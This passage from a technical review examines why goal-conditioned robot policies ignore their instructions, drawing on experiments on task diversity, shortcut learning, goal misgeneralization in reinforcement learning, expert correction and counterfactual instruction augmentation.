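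Longer training can reverse the switch. Wurgaft and colleagues found that at intermediate diversity, networks first learned the general solution and later replaced it with memorisation. The delay before this replacement grew superlinearly with the number of tasks. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives the same order of events in a solvable model of documents on different topics. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the test loss rose while the training loss kept falling when there were few tasks, but both fell when there were many. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* hypothesises that above some critical diversity, a network never goes back to memorising.

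"Memorising" means different things in these experiments. In the labelling task, the memorising network can ignore its prompt, but in the regression task it has to compare the examples in the prompt with its stored rules to find the rule that fits. The regression network is closer to π₀, which uses the instruction to select a remembered location. The regression threshold is therefore evidence about how a network uses its task information, and only the labelling task bears on whether it uses that information at all.

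### Many goals in separate datasets

Robot datasets can contain many goals overall but few in any one setting. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo et al., 2025) examined 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings. The 27 datasets contained 182,158 tasks, but only 165 tasks occurred in more than one dataset, and most of the datasets had fewer than ten tasks. In a simulator, the researchers told three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, and all three tried to pick up a coke can, a task from a different dataset.

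Xing and colleagues describe the recordings with two variables. One, u, covers what should determine the action, such as the instruction and the object's position. The other, v, covers what should not, such as the viewpoint. They measure the link between them as

2 I(u; v) / (H(u) + H(v))

For two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints, the normalized mutual information between task and viewpoint equals 4 / (C + 4), where C is the sum of the task and viewpoint entropies within each dataset. The numerator is constant because the viewpoint always reveals which dataset a recording came from, which is 1 bit. More variety within the datasets increases the denominator, so Xing and colleagues conclude that variety weakens the shortcut.

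But we can't tell from the measure whether the goal is redundant, as a few cases show. In each case, all tasks in a dataset are equally common, as are all viewpoints, and the task is independent of the viewpoint.

| Contents of each dataset | Strength of the link | Uncertainty about the task, given the viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 1 viewpoint | 1 | 0 bits |
| 1 task, 16 viewpoints | 1/3 | 0 bits |
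| 4 tasks, 4 viewpoints | 1/3 | 2 bits |
| 16 tasks, 1 viewpoint | 1/3 | 4 bits |

With one task and 16 viewpoints, the link between viewpoint and task looks much weaker than with a single viewpoint, but the policy can still infer the task from the viewpoint. Only additional tasks make the instruction informative. If additional viewpoints also reduce shortcuts, they must do so in another way, perhaps by making the viewpoint a harder cue to learn.

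In a controlled experiment, Xing and colleagues trained three policies on pairs of simulated datasets, each with its own range of viewpoints and its own bowl positions, then tested them with the viewpoints of one dataset and the bowl positions of the other. Widening the range of viewpoints within each dataset, or bringing the two ranges closer together, made all three policies rely less on the viewpoint as a shortcut.

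However, each scene contained only one bowl, so the image showed the policy where to reach. One of the three policies, Diffusion Policy, received no instruction and still improved. The experiment therefore shows how a policy learns to look for the bowl and disregard the viewpoint, but not how it learns to use its instruction.

More bowl positions in each dataset helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy. Xing and colleagues suggest that language helps a network identify which features matter. But they used different settings for each model, so the difference could have other causes.

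More variety can also make the problem worse. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten and gave each task its own viewpoint, MiniVLA, one of the two VLAs, fell to zero success on swapped combinations. The number of tasks had not changed, but each viewpoint now identified a single task.

Xing and colleagues tested the effect of the instruction more directly on a real robot. They fine-tuned π₀ on two tasks, each filmed from a different viewpoint, and then requested each task with the camera at the other task's viewpoint.

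| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third task, filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| With artificial images of both tasks from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The artificial images are the more informative change because they added no new goals. There were still two instructions, but each viewpoint now occurred with both, so the viewpoint no longer revealed the task. The remaining shortcuts may be due to flaws in the generated images, which could help a network tell them from real ones.

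The third task worked even better, but it added a new instruction and more demonstrations as well as a second goal for each viewpoint. The researchers judged the shortcut score by watching the robot, so small differences in the score mean little. The drop from 0.6 is large in both cases, though.

### More goals overall or more goals per scene

Collecting more goals can mean adding new scenes, each with its own goal, or adding goals to scenes that already have one. These affect the training loss differently. The table assumes that all combinations are equally common and that different goals require different actions.

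| Recordings | Uncertainty about the goal | Uncertainty given the scene | Can a goal-blind policy reach the lowest loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenes, each with its own goal | 6.6 bits | 0 bits | Yes |
| 1,000 scenes, each with its own goal | 10.0 bits | 0 bits | Yes |
| 10 scenes, each with the same 10 goals | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits | No |
| 10 scenes, each with 10 goals of its own | 6.6 bits | 3.3 bits | No |

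If each scene has only one goal, going from 100 scenes to 1,000 gives a policy that ignores the goal more to memorise, but doesn't raise the lowest loss it can reach. Ten goals in the same scene are enough to raise it.

The robot evidence mostly suggests that policies are less likely to ignore the goal when each scene has more goals. LIBERO-Goal, where ten goals share one scene, is the suite on which policies without instructions fail. The artificial viewpoints reduced π₀'s shortcuts without adding a goal. Policies trained on Open X-Embodiment still carried out the wrong task, even though the dataset has more than 180,000.

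The evidence for increasing the total number of goals comes from the labelling experiments, where networks learned to use a redundant prompt once there were enough items to memorise. But those networks were small transformers trained from random weights, and the labels were arbitrary, so each one had to be memorised separately. In robot data, a viewpoint or background may identify a whole group of tasks, which leaves the network far less to memorise. A pretrained VLA might also start using the prompt much earlier than these transformers did, because it can already process text. No experiment here varies the total number of goals in robot recordings while keeping one goal per scene, so the size of this effect for robots is unknown.

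The total number of goals may matter more for what a policy learns from its instruction. With ten goals in one scene, a policy has to respond to the instruction, but it can treat each instruction as a label for a memorised movement. The regression experiments suggest that a network stops relying on memorised solutions when there are too many to learn.

The kind of variety matters as well as the amount. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces that the training tasks occupy, rather than by the number of tasks. It shows that this diversity can let a network solve tasks that had zero probability in training. A thousand instructions give a robot policy more labels to learn, but if the objects they refer to are always in the same places, the policy can succeed in training without learning to find them.

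## Can rewards, interaction or a teacher supply what demonstrations lack?

Most of the policies discussed so far learned by copying recorded actions. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions itself and receives a reward for reaching the goal. Whether it loses reward by ignoring the goal depends on which goals it receives in which situations.

### The return lost by ignoring the goal

Suppose a robot in the corridor without a lamp gets a reward of 1 for taking the requested branch and 0 otherwise. A policy that follows the instruction gets 1 on every run. The best goal-blind policy always takes the branch that users request more often.

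| Share of runs with the more common goal | Return of the best goal-blind policy | Return lost | Bits the goal adds to a recording of the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.081 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

More generally, let Q(s, a, g) be the return that follows from taking action a in state s under goal g and acting well afterwards. Ignoring the goal at s costs

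Σ₍g₎ p(g | s) max₍a₎ Q(s, a, g) − max₍a₎ Σ₍g₎ p(g | s) Q(s, a, g)

The left-hand sum uses the best action for each goal, while the right-hand sum uses a single action for all of them. The difference is zero if one action is best for every goal that occurs in s. If the scene reveals the goal, only one goal occurs there, so the policy loses no reward by ignoring the goal input.

Reward helps when the goal matters only briefly. If the fork is a small part of the run and both goals are equally common, ignoring the goal barely raises the average cloning loss but still halves the return. Engineers can also increase the penalty for a wrong turn. With a penalty of 99 points, the policy that always takes the more common branch in the 99% case earns 0.99 − 0.01 × 99 = 0 on average. But no penalty has any effect if the less common goal never occurs.

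On the other hand, an agent may learn less from each exception than a cloned policy does. Let p be the probability that the policy takes the correct turn. The gradient on the log odds of that turn is 1 − p under the log loss but p(1 − p) under the expected return. If the policy has learned to turn left 99% of the time, p = 0.01 when the user asks for "right", and the two gradients are 0.99 and about 0.01. Every demonstration of that command shows a right turn, whereas the agent turns right in only one such run in a hundred and so is seldom rewarded for it. Gradient starvation could therefore be worse with reward than with cloning, unless the agent keeps exploring.

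### Agents that learned a place instead of an object

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that keep their skills in a new situation but use them for something other than what earned the reward. One agent was trained on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

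The coin plays a role similar to that of an ignored goal input, although the agent received only the screen image and no separate goal input. The coin's position should determine where the agent goes, but in training the coin was always at the end of the level, so its position added no information.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that the agent scored nearly the same when the coin was invisible, so it had apparently been collecting misplaced coins by accident. Another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that the trained agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

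Breaking the correlation in training changed the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to go for the coin when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and that more such levels helped further. In Shah and colleagues' version, spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere.

The problem was harder to fix in a maze. Langosco and colleagues first trained an agent with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner, then trained others with the cheese placed at random in a region around that corner. Agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Once the cheese's position varied, the corner was an imperfect guide, so the reward already favoured following the cheese. Redundancy therefore can't explain this result, but we would expect it if the network learned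 the location first and had little left to gain from the cheese.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) varies how often the cheese is away from the corner and how far away it can be. It tests training methods that select levels with high regret, where the agent's return falls far short of the best possible. When levels with the cheese away from the corner are rare, they hardly affect the average return, but a policy that ignores the cheese has high regret on them. The methods increased the share of these levels in training and in some cases reduced goal misgeneralization. They still need a level generator that sometimes produces such levels.

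Longer interaction can also supply the missing situations. In a grid game by Shah and colleagues, agents earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 when a monster caught them. Shields gave no reward but protected against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, and in longer tests they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period without monsters and behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200-step episodes.

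In another game, the agent's own behaviour produced the missing situation. The agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. It learned to chop quickly and destroyed nearly all the trees. It then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. When regrowth had no minimum rate, the trees died out and the agent could not recover. A goal-conditioned agent can't produce a conflict between scene and instruction in this way if someone else chooses the instruction and always matches it to the scene.

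An agent may keep failing even when it receives a direct signal of failure. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, often with a partner that visited them in the correct order. The agent also received its past reward as an input. When the researchers substituted a partner that used a wrong order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than a random policy. Every partner in training had used the correct order, so the agent had never been penalised for following one.

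These reinforcement-learning experiments show that reward does not stop a network from relying on a shortcut, but none of the agents had an explicit goal input. Shah and colleagues also discuss language models, which do receive a written request, but the errors they describe are not cases of ignoring it. For example, Gopher was given ten sample dialogues about expressions with two unknowns, then output the question "What's 6?" before computing 6 + 2. To test whether an agent trained by reward also learns to ignore its goal input, researchers could train a goal-conditioned agent in scenes that each have a fixed goal, then swap the goals.

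### A robot that loses nothing by ignoring its subgoal

Saxena, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *VADAR*, found that removing a goal input can even help. They trained simulated robots on long tasks divided into subgoals, using methods in which a critic network estimates the return from each action and the policy learns to prefer actions with high estimates. The usual design gives both networks the current subgoal. On Tool-Hang, a manipulation task, giving the subgoal only to the critic made learning smoother and raised the final success rate. With a different training algorithm, the two designs performed similarly.

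The current subgoal in these tasks is the first one the robot has not yet completed, and the state determines which ones are complete. If the policy can observe which ones are complete, H(G | S) = 0 and the subgoal is redundant in both training and use, so the policy can ignore it without performing worse. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the extra input causes problems at the boundaries between subgoals.

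Another comparison suggests that removing the subgoal input does not help much by itself. In a task where the robot had to put a pan and a sponge in a sink, policies with and without the subgoal did about equally well once training also took later subgoals into account. Before that change, both policies could complete one step in a way that spoiled the next, for instance by dropping the pan where the sponge could not rest on it.

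None of this applies to a robot that has to do different tasks from the same state, because a policy without a goal input has no information about which task to do.

### Asking an expert about the policy's own mistakes

The experiments on copying past actions showed that cloned policies reach states that are missing from the expert's demonstrations. Asking the expert what to do in those states, as DAgger does, teaches the policy to recover from its mistakes and can also make the goal more informative.

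In the 20-step corridor, the operator never takes the wrong branch, but a cloned policy sometimes does, and the expert then tells it to turn round. The data now include the same position under both instructions, with a different action for each, as they did when the operator changed the instruction during a run. The goal is therefore no longer redundant at that position.

This works only because both instructions occur at the fork. When the lamp always matches the instruction, a policy that follows the lamp always takes the requested branch, so the expert has nothing to correct, however many runs the engineer collects. Yet the policy may still turn left at a lit lamp when told "right". To expose the fault, the engineer must choose some instructions independently of the lamp. The policy then makes mistakes, and the expert's corrections show that it should follow the instruction.

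If the training set keeps old corrections, the policy continues to learn from them after it has stopped making those mistakes. If the training set keeps only recent runs, the goal may again be predictable from the position as the policy improves.

### A teacher that can answer for any goal

An operator records one action at a time for one goal, but a planner can compute actions from the same state for many different goals. When engineers train a fast policy to copy the planner, they choose which state-goal pairs to query, and this choice determines I(A; G | S).

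If the planner always gives the same answer for the same state and goal, H(A | S, G) = 0 and therefore

I(A; G | S) = H(A | S)

The goal then adds exactly as much information as there is variety in the planner's answers at each state. For example, at a junction with eight possible destinations, the route might go left to four, straight on to two and right to two. The table assumes the engineer asks about the chosen destinations equally often.

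| Destinations the engineer asks about at the junction | Uncertainty about the goal | Bits the goal adds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the one the robot was heading for | 0 bits | 0 |
| Two that both require a left turn | 1 bit | 0 |
| One to the left and one to the right | 1 bit | 1 |
| All eight | 3 bits | 1.5 |

If the engineer runs the planner in 1,000 rooms with one fixed destination per room, the data have the same gap as an operator's recordings, because the planner's answers never show how a different goal would change the action in that room.

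Asking about two goals at exactly the same observation also stops the network from fitting the data by memorising an action for each image. It can do that when every image is unique, even if the engineer draws the goals at random, but no function of the image alone can give both a left turn and a right turn for the same image. If the teacher is a slow planner, the most useful queries are at states where the routes to different goals separate.

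### Adding instructions to recorded images

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, applied a similar idea to recordings that already existed. They started with robot navigation data that had no instructions, and a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote some that described what the robot had done. They then added counterfactual examples in three steps:

- They divided each recording into simple movements such as "turn left" or "go forward".
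- At the boundaries between these movements, Gemini proposed another instruction that the robot could have followed, along with the simple command it would require.
- A small policy, trained to carry out simple commands, generated the next eight steps of movement.

If the robot had turned right towards a hallway, for instance, the new example might pair the same image with a left turn and an instruction to go to a door on the left. The final dataset had 65,000 instructions for what the robots had done and 86,000 counterfactual movements.

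Glossop and colleagues justify the design with a lower bound. Let C be the simple command that describes a movement. Because C follows from the action, it can't carry more information about the instruction than the action does:

I(A; G | S) ≥ I(C; G | S) = H(C | S) − H(C | S, G)

If an image occurs equally often with each of four commands, and each instruction specifies one of them, the instruction adds at least 2 bits of information. The researchers acknowledge that the link between their method and this bound is heuristic.

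They trained two otherwise identical VLAs, one with the counterfactual examples and one without, and tested them on a real robot with 27 instructions, five times each. The table shows totals of the published counts.

| Type of instruction | Successes with counterfactual examples | Successes without |
|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 24 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Move along or between things | 27 of 45 | 2 of 45 |
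| Move to a place relative to something | 17 of 45 | 14 of 45 |
| All | 68 of 135 (50%) | 23 of 135 (17%) |

Glossop and colleagues report an overall improvement of 27%, but these counts give 33 percentage points. They also say the ordinary VLA largely ignored language, though it reached the requested side of a pillar in all ten trials, five on the left and five on the right. If the robot started from the same place each time, the VLA must have used the instruction to choose a side. The VLA with counterfactual examples succeeded in only two of ten such trials.

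A test with a robot arm gives clearer evidence about the cause, because the researchers ran each task with and without distracting objects. Without distractors, when the scene itself suggests the task, the VLA with counterfactual examples succeeded in 35 of 60 trials and the ordinary VLA in 32. With distractors, the counts for the individual tasks add up to 32 successes for the VLA with counterfactual examples (the published total is 35) and 19 for the ordinary one. So the added examples helped mainly when the policy needed the instruction to tell which task to do.

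When the ordinary VLA fails, it also seems to fall back on a default behavior. With distractors present, it put a mushroom on a plate in eight of ten trials when asked to, but never managed to put it in a pot or on a cloth. The other VLA succeeded four times with the plate, eight with the pot and twice with the cloth.

These results support the view that missing combinations of image and instruction cause much of the neglect. After training on the counterfactual data, a smaller network without a pretrained vision-language backbone scored 44 of 135 in the navigation test. That is nearly twice the ordinary VLA's score, so in this case the data mattered more than the backbone. But the added examples also gave the policies more practice with turns. A stricter control would add the same number of generated movements but keep a single instruction for each image.

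The trained policy also did better than a system that used the teacher's components directly. When a vision-language model chose a simple command at each step and the small policy carried it out, the robot succeeded in 26 of 135 trials. That system used an older vision-language model, so the comparison isn't exact. But the system also had to choose each command without knowing what would happen next, whereas the model that wrote the training examples could use information from the whole recording.

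### When the added action is wrong

Changing the instruction in a recording helps only if the action is also changed to match. If an engineer takes a recording of a left turn and replaces "left" with "right" but keeps the action, the data contain the same action for both instructions. The original recordings had no example of what to do at a lit lamp when told "right", but the altered ones teach the policy to turn left there, which trains it to ignore its goal.

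Wrong actions in the added examples can also teach the policy to respond incorrectly to the goal. If every added example pairs "right" with a left turn and "left" with a right turn, the instruction adds a full bit of information about the action, and the policy learns to do the opposite of what the user asks. Mutual information measures how strongly the action depends on the goal, but not whether the dependence is correct. Random errors weaken this dependence. If 30% of the examples at the fork show the wrong turn, the goal adds only about 0.12 bits, and a policy that reproduces the data goes the wrong way 30% of the time.

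Eleven people judged a sample of 440 labels from the navigation data, and rated about 60% of the descriptions and 70% of the counterfactual examples as correct. Many of the faulty counterfactual movements would probably have ended in a collision. The trained policy still avoided obstacles well, and the gains show that imperfect examples can teach a policy to use its instruction. A planner with an accurate map should make fewer such errors, but it cannot give a correct answer for a goal that is impossible in the scene.

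The added examples also stop after one short movement, because there are no images of what the robot would have seen next. When a person walked in front of the robot, its success rate fell from 63% to 37% in the morning and to 43% at night, often because it did not return to its task after avoiding them. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the missing images may be responsible, though the policy's slow reactions could be too. A teacher available during training could fill this gap, because engineers can run the policy under a changed goal and ask the teacher what to do in each state the policy reaches.
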